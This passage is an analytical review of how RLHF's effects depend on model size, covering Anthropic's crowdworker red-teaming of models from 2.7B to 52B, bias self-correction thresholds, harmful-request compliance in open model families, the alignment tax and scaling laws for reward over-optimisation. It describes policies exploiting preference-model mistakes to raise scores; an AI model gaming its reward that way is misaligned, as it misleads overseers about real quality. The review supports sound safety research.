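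They then scored OLMo 3 at 7B and 32B from pretraining through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The scores stayed flat or fell before post-training and rose during it, at both sizes and in both the Instruct and Think versions. The exception was the extra SFT for the Instruct models, which lowered their scores. The 32B Think model's score peaked at 34.3%, after the final round of reinforcement learning.

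This is evidence against the idea that post-training generally makes explanations less faithful. It is much less informative about RLHF, because the reinforcement learning in OLMo 3 mostly rewards answers that a program can check. Some of the rise may also come from the base models being poor at writing explanations when asked, which would be weak evidence about their honesty. Mayne and colleagues discuss the direction of the change at each size, but a claim that RLHF's effect grows with scale would also require showing that the change was larger at 32B. Anyone could run the same-answer measure on these checkpoints, but two sizes are too few to reveal a turning point at 13B.

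## Are larger RLHF-trained models harder to provoke and better at correcting bias?

Anthropic reported that larger RLHF-trained models were harder to provoke into bad behaviour, and that models with at least 22B parameters could reduce their own bias when told to. The first trend appeared in a preference model's scores but not in the attackers' own ratings, and no open study has tested it with a matched series of models. Other studies found that open models far smaller than 22B can reduce their bias when told to, so 22B isn't a general minimum. But those studies used measures that make improvement in small models easier to see, so Anthropic's threshold may still be right for its own series.

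### Attacks on twelve models

In 2022 Ganguli and colleagues asked 324 US crowdworkers to make an AI assistant say offensive or harmful things. The workers chose their own topics and didn't know which model they were talking to. They made 38,961 attacks on models of 2.7B, 13B and 52B parameters, each in four versions:

- The plain version was a base model with one sample conversation in its prompt.
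- The prompted version had 14 sample conversations that showed a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.
- In the rejection sampling version, the prompted model wrote 16 responses and a preference model picked the two least harmful to show the worker.
- The RLHF version was the prompted model after reinforcement learning against a preference model.

Because RLHF started from the prompted model, the experiment has a before and an after at three sizes, which few studies do.

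Ganguli and colleagues measured the success of attacks in two ways. Workers rated each of their own attacks from 0 to 4, and a preference model scored every response. The worst response score in a conversation counted as the score for that conversation.

| Version | Trend with size, preference model's score | Trend with size, workers' ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | flat | none clear |
| Prompted | flat | none clear |
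| Rejection sampling | flat | none clear |
| RLHF | harder to provoke | none clear |

The published finding relies on the scores in the middle column. This is a weakness because RLHF trains a model to raise this kind of score, and the model sometimes does so by exploiting the preference model's mistakes.

The workers' ratings are subjective. When other people reviewed 1,000 of the conversations, agreement on how well the attacks had worked was low (a kappa of 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But random disagreement should mostly average out over thousands of attacks. With 2,498 attacks on the smallest RLHF model and 3,081 on the largest, a difference of about 0.1 on the five-point scale should be detectable if the attacks were independent. Because about 50 workers made 80% of the attacks, they weren't fully independent and the smallest detectable difference is larger,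 but a large trend should still have been visible.

The preference model grew along with the policy, so its size could have caused the trend. The rejection sampling results are partial evidence against this, because those models also used preference models of their own size, and the small ones were as hard to provoke as the large ones. A 2.7B preference model can apparently pick a harmless response out of 16. But reinforcement learning optimizes much more strongly for high scores, and may exploit mistakes in a small preference model that 16 samples would miss. Training all three policies against the same 52B preference model would show whether the trend comes from the size of the policy or of the preference model.

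Outsiders can check part of this finding without the model weights. The public data includes each conversation, the worker's rating, the preference model's score, and the model's size and version. A researcher could have people or newer models judge the 7,871 conversations that involved RLHF models. If these independent judges also found less harm at 52B, the objection about the score would be much weaker. This would check the measurement only on Anthropic's models, and a different RLHF series could still behave differently.

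Workers found the prompted models no harder to provoke than the plain ones, although the same 14 conversations had reduced toxicity in Anthropic's earlier tests, which used a fixed list of prompts. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the fixed prompts were less adversarial than a live attacker. Nearly all open studies of harmful requests use fixed prompts, so they might miss a trend that appears with live attackers, or find one that doesn't.

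### Three tests of self-correction

In 2023 Ganguli and colleagues tested whether models can avoid biased answers when someone simply asks them to, which they call moral self-correction. They used three benchmarks:

- **BBQ** has 58,492 multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. In one, a grandfather and grandson are trying to book a ride, and the question is who was uncomfortable using the phone. The ambiguous version gives no clue, so the right answer is that it can't be determined.
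- **Winogender** asks for the missing pronoun in a sentence about, say, a nurse's shift. The researchers calculated the correlation between the model's probability of a female pronoun for each of 60 occupations and the real share of women in it.
- **The admissions test** asks whether a law professor should accept a student into a class. The researchers changed only the student's race and compared the model's probability of answering yes.

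Each model answered under three conditions: the question alone, the question with a request to avoid bias, and the question with that request plus written reasoning about how to follow it.

On BBQ, the bias score without instructions stayed near 0 in the smaller models and rose abruptly starting at 22B, to a maximum of about 0.20. At 175B, asking the model to avoid bias cut the score by 43%, and the same request with reasoning cut it by 84%.

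On Winogender, the correlation between the models' choice of female pronouns and the share of women in each occupation was about 0.6 at every size when the prompt had no instructions about bias. Asking the models to avoid bias lowered the correlation only in those with 22B or more parameters. When the 175B model was also asked to reason before answering, the correlation was close to 0, mostly because the model chose "their".

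The request made no visible difference on the admissions test in models smaller than 52B. Without the request, the 52B model was about 15 percentage points less likely to admit Black students than white students, and with it, about 5 points more likely. At 175B the gap without the request was 3 points, so this test doesn't show a steady trend with size.

### Small models had little bias to correct

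The BBQ result is weaker evidence for a threshold than it looks. A model can't reduce a bias score that is already 0, and a small model can get a score of 0 by guessing. On ambiguous questions, the score is the share of answers that fit the stereotype minus the share that go against it. These invented figures show the problem:

| Model | "Can't be determined" | Fits the stereotype | Goes against it | Bias score |
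| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small, question alone | 34% | 33% | 33% | 0.00 |
| Small, asked to avoid bias | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.00 |
| Large, question alone | 70% | 25% | 5% | 0.20 |
| Large, asked to avoid bias | 93% | 5% | 2% | 0.03 |

The small model improves more than the large one, from 34% to 80% correct, but its bias score doesn't change. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) gives a real example of how a weak model can seem neutral. Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 3B tended to choose option A whichever group the question was about.

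Winogender is better evidence, because models of every size had a clear bias that the request could have reduced. But it can also miss an effect, since the smaller models could have partly followed the request without changing the correlation. If a model moves half its probability to "their" for every occupation, its probability of a female pronoun halves everywhere and the correlation stays the same.

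### RLHF mattered most in the largest models

The main text shows the effect of RLHF steps only at 175B, but the appendix plots it for all eight sizes. On BBQ, more RLHF lowered the bias score most at 175B. On the admissions test, it had the largest effect in models above 22B. When asked to avoid bias, the 175B model discriminated against Black students by 15 points after 50 steps, reached equal treatment at around 600, and favoured Black students by 10 points after 1,000.

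These results show how the effect of RLHF changes with model size, but they come from one training recipe. Smaller models also had little measured bias for RLHF to remove on either test, so part of the interaction between size and RLHF could again come from how bias was measured.

The number of RLHF steps made no clear difference on Winogender at any model size. The 22B threshold was present after 50 steps and was the same after 1,000, so it may depend little on RLHF. If so, it might also appear in models trained with SFT alone. Anthropic's checkpoints start at 50 steps, so they can't show whether it does, but the possibility makes open models without RLHF more useful for testing the claim.

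### Pythia trained on Anthropic's comparisons

*More RLHF, More Trust?* tested its three Pythia models, and also LLaMA 7B, before training, after SFT, and after either PPO or DPO. The averages over all four models were:

| Test | Change from the base model | Stage mainly responsible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with stereotypes | up 150% | SFT |
| Failure to recognise a wrong action | from 56.8% to 38.3% (PPO) or 40.3% (DPO) | SFT, then PPO or DPO |
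| Correct answers on TruthfulQA | down 25% | SFT |
| Leaks of private information | up 12% | PPO or DPO |
| Toxic language | negligible | none |

PPO and DPO gave similar results on most tests. The study plots each size separately and reports that bias and truthfulness each changed in the same direction across the models, but it doesn't claim that the effects grow or shrink with size.

It does give exact figures by size for perplexity, which here measures how unsure a model is about the words it produces:

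| Model | Base | SFT | PPO | DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 1.4B | 7.10 | 6.32 | 6.25 | 6.15 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 6.78 | 6.64 | 6.43 | 6.40 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 6.55 | 6.08 | 5.92 | 6.02 |

Training made every model more certain. The change was largest at 1.4B and smallest at 2.8B under both methods, so it again showed no steady trend with size.

Even a steady trend would have been hard to interpret. All sizes shared the same data and preference model, but the PPO learning rate was 200 times lower at 6.9B (0.00000002) than at 1.4B (0.000004). If the largest model had changed least, the lower learning rate would have been an obvious possible explanation.

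The two largest effects are also hard to interpret. In the bias test, the model is asked whether it agrees with 1,152 stereotyped statements, and every "yes" counts as biased. In the ethics test, it is asked whether each of 983 actions is wrong, and because all of them are, every "no" counts as a failure. A model that simply learned to say "yes" more often would look both more biased and more ethical, which is the pattern the study found. The study also suggests that training made the models more inclined to agree with users, which fits this explanation for the bias result. Adding statements that deserve a "no" would show how much of each effect is real.

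The rise in bias may not contradict Anthropic's finding that more RLHF lowers bias, because *More RLHF, More Trust?* tests a different claim. Most of the rise came during SFT, whereas Anthropic's measurements start 50 steps into reinforcement learning. The bias tests also differ, and *More RLHF, More Trust?* didn't compare answers with and without a request to avoid bias. Its models are also all below the 22B threshold.

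### Self-correction well below 22B

Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024) tested the threshold directly in *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction*. They used Anthropic's prompt format to test seven models on Winogender and part of BBQ. The models were GPT-2 at 355M and 774M, OLMo at 1B, Phi-3 at 3.8B, and Llama 2 at 7B, 13B and 70B.

Asking models to avoid bias improved the results of every model from 3.8B upwards, the size Liu and colleagues give as the threshold. The same request made the 1B model worse on some tests, and the two GPT-2 models couldn't give answers in the right format. Adding written reasoning was less reliable, and only the 70B model gained from it on every task.

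This contradicts the idea that no model below 22B can correct itself, but it doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong about its own series. Going from 1B to 3.8B also means switching from OLMo to Phi-3, which has different training data and was trained for safety. Phi-3 even beat Llama 2 70B on BBQ, so size wasn't the main factor there. Liu and colleagues note that no open series with the same training covers the range of sizes they tested.

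The other reason is that they scored BBQ by counting correct answers and Winogender by counting neutral pronouns. Both measures can improve when Anthropic's bias score and correlation do not, as in the invented table above. Scoring the same answers both ways would take little work and might move the threshold without any change in the models.

*BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He et al., 2025) found similar abilities in six newer open models with 7B or 8B parameters. A short warning about bias raised the share of BBQ responses that didn't follow the stereotype by 0.1 to 20 percentage points, while asking the model to reason about avoiding bias raised it by 8 to 49 points. With reasoning, Qwen2.5 7B went from 44% to 87%. As in Anthropic's study, reasoning usually helped more than an instruction alone. The paper also reports that the warning worked better in larger models.

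Their prompts named two people and asked the model to choose one, so a model that picked at random would score 50%. Five of the six models started between 44% and 54%. Much of the models' improvement may therefore come from learning to decline to choose, rather than overcoming a preference for the stereotype.

Models should decline to answer when a question gives too little information, but they can decline too often. *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models told to watch for bias often answered "unknown" even when the text contained the answer. Anthropic's models had a milder version of this problem. On questions with enough information, they were most accurate when they weren't asked to avoid bias and least accurate when they were asked to avoid it and to reason, though accuracy stayed high. A replication should include questions with and without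 enough information, so that a model can't get a perfect score by always declining to answer.

Other studies measure bias without asking the model to avoid it. Anthropic's models became sharply more biased on BBQ at 22B, but this jump doesn't seem to generalise. *CoBia* (2025) tested Qwen2.5 at five sizes from 3B to 72B and found no clear relationship between size and bias; the 32B model was the safest. In *McBE* (2025), a Chinese benchmark, scores improved gradually from 0.5B to 32B, with smaller gains at the larger sizes. Both use different tests from Anthropic's, and neither measures self-correction.

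### Harmful requests in open families

No open study repeats the red-teaming experiment with live attackers and a matched series of models. The closest is *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), which found that larger Qwen2.5 instruct models were steadily better at resisting harmful requests. The study also fine-tuned Pythia and Qwen2.5 models as classifiers, with no safety training, and the larger ones weren't always more robust.

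This resembles Anthropic's finding that only the RLHF models improved with size. However, the classifiers and instruct models did different tasks, so the comparison can't show what safety training added.

*Code Red!* (2025) also found that larger open models gave fewer harmful answers, in its case to programming requests. It offers the alternative explanation that organisations able to train very large models can also afford more safety work. Comparing models from different families can't rule this out.

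Differences between developers are certainly large. *SafeTune* (2026) sent the same 137 harmful prompts to four models of about 1B parameters:

| Model | Harmful answers |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 102 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 74 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 8 |

Any effect of size would have to be very large to stand out against gaps like these. Newer releases complicate the comparison further. In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026), Gemma 3 4B complied with 7.3% of harmful requests, and the older, larger Gemma 2 9B complied with 12%. In the Llama family, the smaller, newer model complied more often, at 3.3% for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. Both size and generation differ within each pair, so neither pair isolates the effect of size.

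*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 open instruct models and concluded that post-training shapes safety behaviour more than size does. Models from the same family behaved alike across generations and sizes. The evidence is only suggestive, because the formal comparison had few models per family and found no statistically significant differences (p = 0.07 for refusing harmless prompts and 0.14 for complying with harmful ones).

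They also found almost no correlation between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it complied with harmful ones (r = −0.03). A replication of the red-teaming study should measure both rates. Anthropic's rejection sampling models were the hardest to provoke overall, but Ganguli and colleagues thought this was because the models tended to be evasive, and a large RLHF model could also improve its score by being evasive.

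*LJ-Bench* (2026) found that Gemma 2B refused between 63% and 92% of harmful requests, depending on how the request was made. When it did comply, its answers were about as specific as those of larger models, so an inability to write useful harmful answers doesn't explain why this small model looked safe.

These studies test whether larger released models are safer, so they neither confirm nor contradict Anthropic's finding that the same RLHF makes a 52B model harder to provoke than a 2.7B one. The same is true of *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025), which found that size had no effect on how stable a model's moral judgements were when it played different characters.

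### Does 22B still mean anything?

The 22B figure probably doesn't apply to other models. Parameter count was a good guide to ability within Anthropic's series because the models were otherwise trained in nearly the same way, but it's a poor guide when comparing models from different years. Pretraining Gemma 3 4B took about 9.6 × 10²² FLOP (6 × 4 billion parameters × 4 trillion tokens). If Anthropic's 22B model saw 400 billion tokens, like the 2022 series, its pretraining took about 5.3 × 10²² FLOP. On that assumption, the 4B model had nearly twice the training computation with less than a fifth of the parameters. It also had better data and learned from a larger teacher model.

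The explanation for the 22B threshold is more likely to last than the number itself. Ganguli and colleagues think that self-correction requires the ability to follow instructions and to understand concepts such as stereotyping, and that their models were good enough at both from 22B. The size needed would then depend on how well a model was trained, as with the 13B turning point for written reasoning. Phi-3's result at 3.8B therefore supports their explanation, even though it contradicts the 22B figure.

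Researchers could test this by plotting self-correction against a separate measure of instruction-following rather than parameter count. If models from different families fell on roughly the same curve, instruction-following ability would be a good explanation for self-correction. If some small models followed other instructions well but ignored requests to avoid bias, ability would not be enough to explain the results. Safety training, which Liu and colleagues credit for Phi-3's success, might also matter.

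This also makes the experiment cheaper. A series built on modern base models from about 0.5B to 8B might show the whole transition, whereas Pythia might not show it even at 12B, because its models were trained on far less text. The red-teaming claim is harder to test with small models because it describes a steady trend rather than a threshold. Such models could show whether the trend exists at their sizes, but not whether it continues to 52B.

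## Does RLHF cost small models ability and help large ones?

In Anthropic's 2022 series, RLHF lowered accuracy on standard tests in models below about 10B parameters and raised it at 13B and 52B. Open experiments show similar losses in some small models, but none seems to have applied the same recipe to models both below and above 10B. Anthropic also found that a policy's reward rises in proportion to the square root of its KL divergence, at a similar rate for every model size. Later work supports the square-root relationship but casts doubt on whether the rate is similar across sizes.

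### The tax and the bonus

An alignment tax is the ability a model loses when developers train it to behave well. If the training raises ability instead, the gain is called an alignment bonus. A large tax would give developers a reason to skip the training.

Bai and colleagues compared base models with their RLHF versions on MMLU (exam questions), LAMBADA (supplying the last word of a passage), HellaSwag (picking a likely continuation), TriviaQA and three sets of science questions. Each test has a zero-shot version, which gives the model only the question, and a few-shot version, which puts solved examples first.

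On the zero-shot tests, RLHF lowered average accuracy for small models and raised it for the 13B and 52B models. The large models improved on every test except TriviaQA. Bai and colleagues published these results as curves, with no table of accuracies. They call the losses in small models "severe" and the gains in large ones "modest". They found a similar pattern on HumanEval, a set of Python problems, when they applied the same RLHF to models already fine-tuned on code.

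They also warn that studying only small models could lead to the wrong conclusion about large ones. A team limited to 1B models would have found that RLHF damages ability, when it improved ability at 52B. This is a problem for outside replications, since the open PPO series on Pythia stop at 6.9B, within the size range where RLHF reduced ability.

RLHF may have raised the large models' zero-shot scores mainly by teaching them what kind of answer a question calls for, rather than by giving them new abilities. On few-shot tests, the large RLHF models did only about as well as the base models, so a few solved examples may help a base model as much as RLHF does. The Python results fit this explanation, because prompting the 52B base code model with sample dialogues worked slightly better than RLHF.

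The format of the tests could also exaggerate the difference between sizes. Bai and colleagues listed the answer options in their multiple-choice questions, which tended to help large models and hurt small ones. They say this makes some improvements look misleadingly sudden. RLHF also narrows the range of responses a model gives, so a model can lose marks on a rigid test because of its phrasing. In Li's comparison of eight algorithms, one model's accuracy differed by 52 points between a strict and a lenient scorer.

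### Why reward follows the square root of KL

During RLHF, Bai and colleagues plotted each policy's preference-model score against √KL. For much of training, the points fell close to a straight line.

They explain this by considering small changes to the policy. Let π be the starting probability of a response, r its score, and δ the amount by which training changes its probability. The changes sum to zero, because probabilities always add up to 1. Adding over all responses gives

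reward gain = Σ δ × r

KL ≈ ½ Σ δ² / π

The first formula is linear in δ and the second is quadratic, so doubling every change doubles the reward gain and quadruples KL. The gain is therefore proportional to √KL. This assumes that a small change can raise the reward, which is reasonable because nobody had optimised the starting policy for that reward.

Take a policy that chooses between a good response with a score of 1 and a bad one with a score of 0, at first with equal probability:

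| Probability of the good response | Reward gain | KL | √KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.071 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.142 |
| 90% | 0.40 | 0.368 | 0.607 |

The gain and √KL both double between the first two rows. By the third row, the gain is 0.66 times √KL instead of 0.71, so the approximation is slightly off.

Bai and colleagues took the straight lines as a sign that most of RLHF consists of small changes in this sense. More tentatively, they suggested that a policy on the line might only be producing some of its existing behaviours more often, and that a departure from the line could indicate a new skill. They also guessed that the line might be an upper limit on the reward for a given KL.

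Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit of this form for a simplified model. They assume that the true scores of the possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For any positive number t, the reward gain can't exceed KL/t + tσ²/2. The value of t that makes this limit tightest is √(2KL)/σ, which gives

reward gain ≤ σ√(2 × KL)

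This limit holds for large changes as well as small ones. If scores are normally distributed, the best possible policy stays on a straight line however far it moves. A straight line is therefore weak evidence that the changes were small or that the policy learned no new skills.

### Forecasting a large model from a small one

When all the policies trained against the same preference model, Bai and colleagues found that the lines for different sizes were roughly parallel. They suggest using this to forecast the result of an expensive run:

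forecast score = large model's starting score + small model's slope × √KL

Suppose a small policy starts at a score of −1 and reaches 1 at a KL of 16. Its slope is 2 ÷ √16, or 0.5. With the same slope, a large policy that starts at 0.5 has a forecast score of 0.5 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5 at that KL. That is a gain of 2 points, so people should prefer its responses to those of the large model before RLHF about 88% of the time.

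In this example, the large policy is 1.5 points ahead both before and after training. Parallel lines would mean that size and RLHF don't interact, at least for reward at equal KL. RLHF's effect on a safety-relevant behaviour could still depend on size, because two policies can earn the same extra reward in different ways.

The formula from Aouad and colleagues suggests that the lines should be parallel when the starting models' responses vary equally in quality at every size. The steepest possible slope is σ√2, where σ measures that variation. If a large model's responses are more uniformly good, it has less to gain from choosing among them. A researcher could check this before any RLHF by sampling responses from each size, scoring them all with one preference model and comparing the spread of scores.

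Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that a larger policy gained less from optimisation against a preference model. They used a 6B preference model, the "gold" model, in place of people. It labelled pairs of responses, and they trained smaller "proxy" preference models on those labels. They then optimised policies against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the responses had really improved.

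With the proxy held fixed, a 6B policy gained less gold score than a 1.2B one, though both peaked at almost the same KL and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The 6B policy must therefore have gained less proxy score too, so the lines weren't parallel, and a forecast based on the 1.2B policy's slope would have been too high for the 6B policy. But this compares only two sizes, and a modest difference in slope might still count as "roughly parallel" in Anthropic's plots.

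*Does RLHF Scale?* extends the comparison to much larger policies. With the same 32B preference model and training strategy, the average improvement from RLHF fell from 4.4% for a 9B policy to 1.9% for a 200B one. PPO and GRPO showed similar trends, although GRPO moved the policy further from its starting point and lengthened its responses more. These figures measure performance on tests, and the large models may have had fewer mistakes to correct. They don't contradict Anthropic's finding that RLHF reduces small models' ability, since the smallest policy was already close to the size at which that loss disappeared.

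### Larger preference models are harder to exploit

The forecast also fails once a policy starts to exploit its preference model. In Bai and colleagues' robustness experiments, scores from the preference model used for training agreed with those from a separate model used for checking until about 150,000 training samples, after which the training scores became higher. Larger preference models were more robust.

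When crowdworkers compared checkpoints from the later "online" runs, they found much less improvement than the preference model's scores implied. A good part of the gap arose because the conversations with crowdworkers differed from the prompts used for scoring. A linear rise in preference-model score therefore doesn't guarantee that users will see steady improvement.

Gao and colleagues measured how the size of the preference model affects this, using proxies from 3M to 3B parameters and a fixed 1.2B policy. With d = √KL, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

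gold gain = d × (α − β log d)

The first term is the straight line and the second is the loss from over-optimisation. They could use the same α for every proxy size, while β was smaller for larger proxies. The gold score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), so a small change in β matters a great deal. These figures are invented, with α set to 1:

| Preference model | β | KL at the peak | Gain at the peak | Gain at a KL of 50 |
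| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 0.4 | 20 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Large | 0.3 | 106 | 3.1 | 2.9 |

At a KL of 50, the policy trained against the small preference model is already getting worse, while the one trained against the larger model is still improving. In a tied series, where each policy has a preference model of its own size, this difference could look like an effect of policy size, even if the policies are compared at equal KL.

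Comparing models at equal KL does help account for differences in the KL penalty. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score depended only on the KL a policy had reached, so a stronger penalty had the same effect as stopping early. They caution that this may depend on the other training settings. KL is still a poor way to compare different methods, because picking the best of several sampled responses reaches a given gold score at a much lower KL than reinforcement learning does.

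The amount of preference data also limits the gain. In the model used by Aouad and colleagues, the gain from M comparisons can't exceed σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Even in the most generous case, where p is 1, 140,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 5.0σ, and ten times as many raise the limit only to 5.4σ.

They tested the dependence on data with preference models of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B, trained on up to 300,000 choices made by a 70B preference model. When the labels had no noise, the predicted curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak reward. At 0.6B, a curve based on log M instead of its square root fitted about equally well, so the data support slow growth more strongly than the exact formula. All the responses came from a single 4B model, and they trained no policy with reinforcement learning, so the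 study can't show whether the slope depends on policy size.

### PPO and DPO on open models

Huang and colleagues trained Pythia models of 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters with the same learning rate and KL coefficient for one million episodes, using four random seeds at each size. The best 6.9B model's summaries beat the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time, with GPT-3.5 as the judge. But two of the 1B runs reached KLs of about 50 and 85, and their summaries won less than 20% of the time, even though both runs had earned a higher reward in training than the other 1B runs. One of the two models had learned to write without spaces between words.

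The preference model may explain why only small models seem to lose ability. Huang and colleagues trained preference models at the same three sizes as the policies and apparently paired each policy with one of its own size. The 1B preference model's choices matched GPT-3.5's on only about 40% of pairs, compared with 73% at 2.8B and 77% at 6.9B. Training the 1B policy against the 6.9B preference model would show whether the loss comes from the policy's small size or from a poor preference model.

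Anyone could use the released models to measure RLHF's effect on general ability, which the win rates of summaries don't measure. The release includes the SFT and PPO versions for every size and seed, and Anthropic's zero-shot tests could be run on all of them. The difference between the SFT and PPO scores would show how much RLHF lowered or raised ability at each size, and the four seeds would show how much that difference varies by chance. The result would apply to RLHF on summaries of Reddit posts, which is much narrower than Anthropic's training.

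Below 1B parameters, the effect of PPO seems to depend heavily on the data. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) tested five small models on three collections of text. PPO left Pythia 70M's reward about the same or slightly lower on all three. Pythia 410M's reward rose by 1.36 points on simple children's stories but fell by 1.04 on Wikipedia articles. A size trend measured on only one collection could therefore be misleading.

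Models trained with DPO can still over-optimise, even though there is no separate preference model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula from Gao and colleagues to DPO and related methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold scores. The formula fitted well, with about half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. Smaller models also relied more on simple features such as length. If a safety test is sensitive to response length, this alone could make its results vary with model size.

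*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that larger models learned more from the same amount of data or compute in reinforcement learning on maths, though the advantage shrank as models grew. It found the same pattern in the Llama 3 family. These results are compatible with the RLHF studies in which larger policies gained less, because a larger model can learn faster and still gain less in total if it starts closer to the best achievable score. However, the study measured progress on the trained task, not the ability on other tasks that the alignment tax concerns.

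### Did the 52B comparisons cause the tax?

Bai and colleagues suggest that one possible cause of the tax is that the comparisons came from 52B models. If this made the scores unreliable for small models, training on them would keep changing a small policy without improving it, and could damage abilities unrelated to the feedback.

The main alternative explanation is that small models forget more during fine-tuning. Bai and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models lost less of what they already knew when fine-tuned on something new. If this explanation is right, RLHF would reduce small models' ability even with ideal comparisons.

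An earlier Anthropic experiment counts against the data explanation. Askell and colleagues added their prompt of sample dialogues before the problems in two Python test sets. Small models did worse with the prompt, while the 13B and 52B models did better. RLHF produces the same pattern, but this experiment involved no preference data and no training on the dialogues. Forgetting can't explain the result either, since the prompt leaves a model's parameters unchanged. The assistant format may just confuse small models.

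The prompt doesn't fully explain why small models lose ability, because on LAMBADA it lowered scores only slightly, and by nearly the same amount at every model size. Some of the small models' loss may still have come from context distillation, which took place before reinforcement learning began.

OpenAI's results give some support to the idea that RLHF makes models forget abilities they learned in pretraining. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that models from early RLHF runs became less accurate on two reading tests, SQuADv2 and DROP, and that mixing pretraining text into the PPO updates reduced the decline. Adding this text doesn't make the preference scores more accurate, so inaccurate scores were probably not the only cause.

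Post-trained Pythia models did worse on LAMBADA and TruthfulQA, while Anthropic found that RLHF improved its large models' TruthfulQA results, with a benefit that grew with size. The Pythia losses don't settle whether RLHF reduces small models' ability, because the open studies used Anthropic's comparison data, and either mismatched data or forgetting would be expected to cause losses in small models.

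To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary the source of the comparisons and the size of the policy independently. They could start from the SFT versions of OLMo 2 1B and 32B, which share their SFT data. One set of comparisons would use responses from the 1B model and the other responses from the 32B model, with the same prompts and judges. Every policy would train against a preference model of the same size, and the researchers would compare zero-shot accuracy at equal KL. The explanations predict different results:

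| Policy | Source of the compared responses | If mismatched data is the cause | If forgetting is the cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1B | 32B model | loses accuracy | loses accuracy |
| 1B | 1B model | little or no loss | loses accuracy |
| 32B | 32B model | no loss | no loss |
| 32B | 1B model | loses accuracy | no loss |

The second and fourth rows are the informative ones. A partial loss in the second row would suggest that both causes contribute.

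A simpler control would use no preference data. The researchers could reward the 1B policy for something a program can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs, and train it until it reached the same KL as in the RLHF run. If its zero-shot accuracy fell as much as it did after RLHF, mismatched comparisons wouldn't be needed to explain the loss. They should first confirm that RLHF lowers the 1B model's accuracy at all. Ai2 trained it on far more text than Anthropic used for its small models, so the size at which RLHF stops lowering accuracy may be different.
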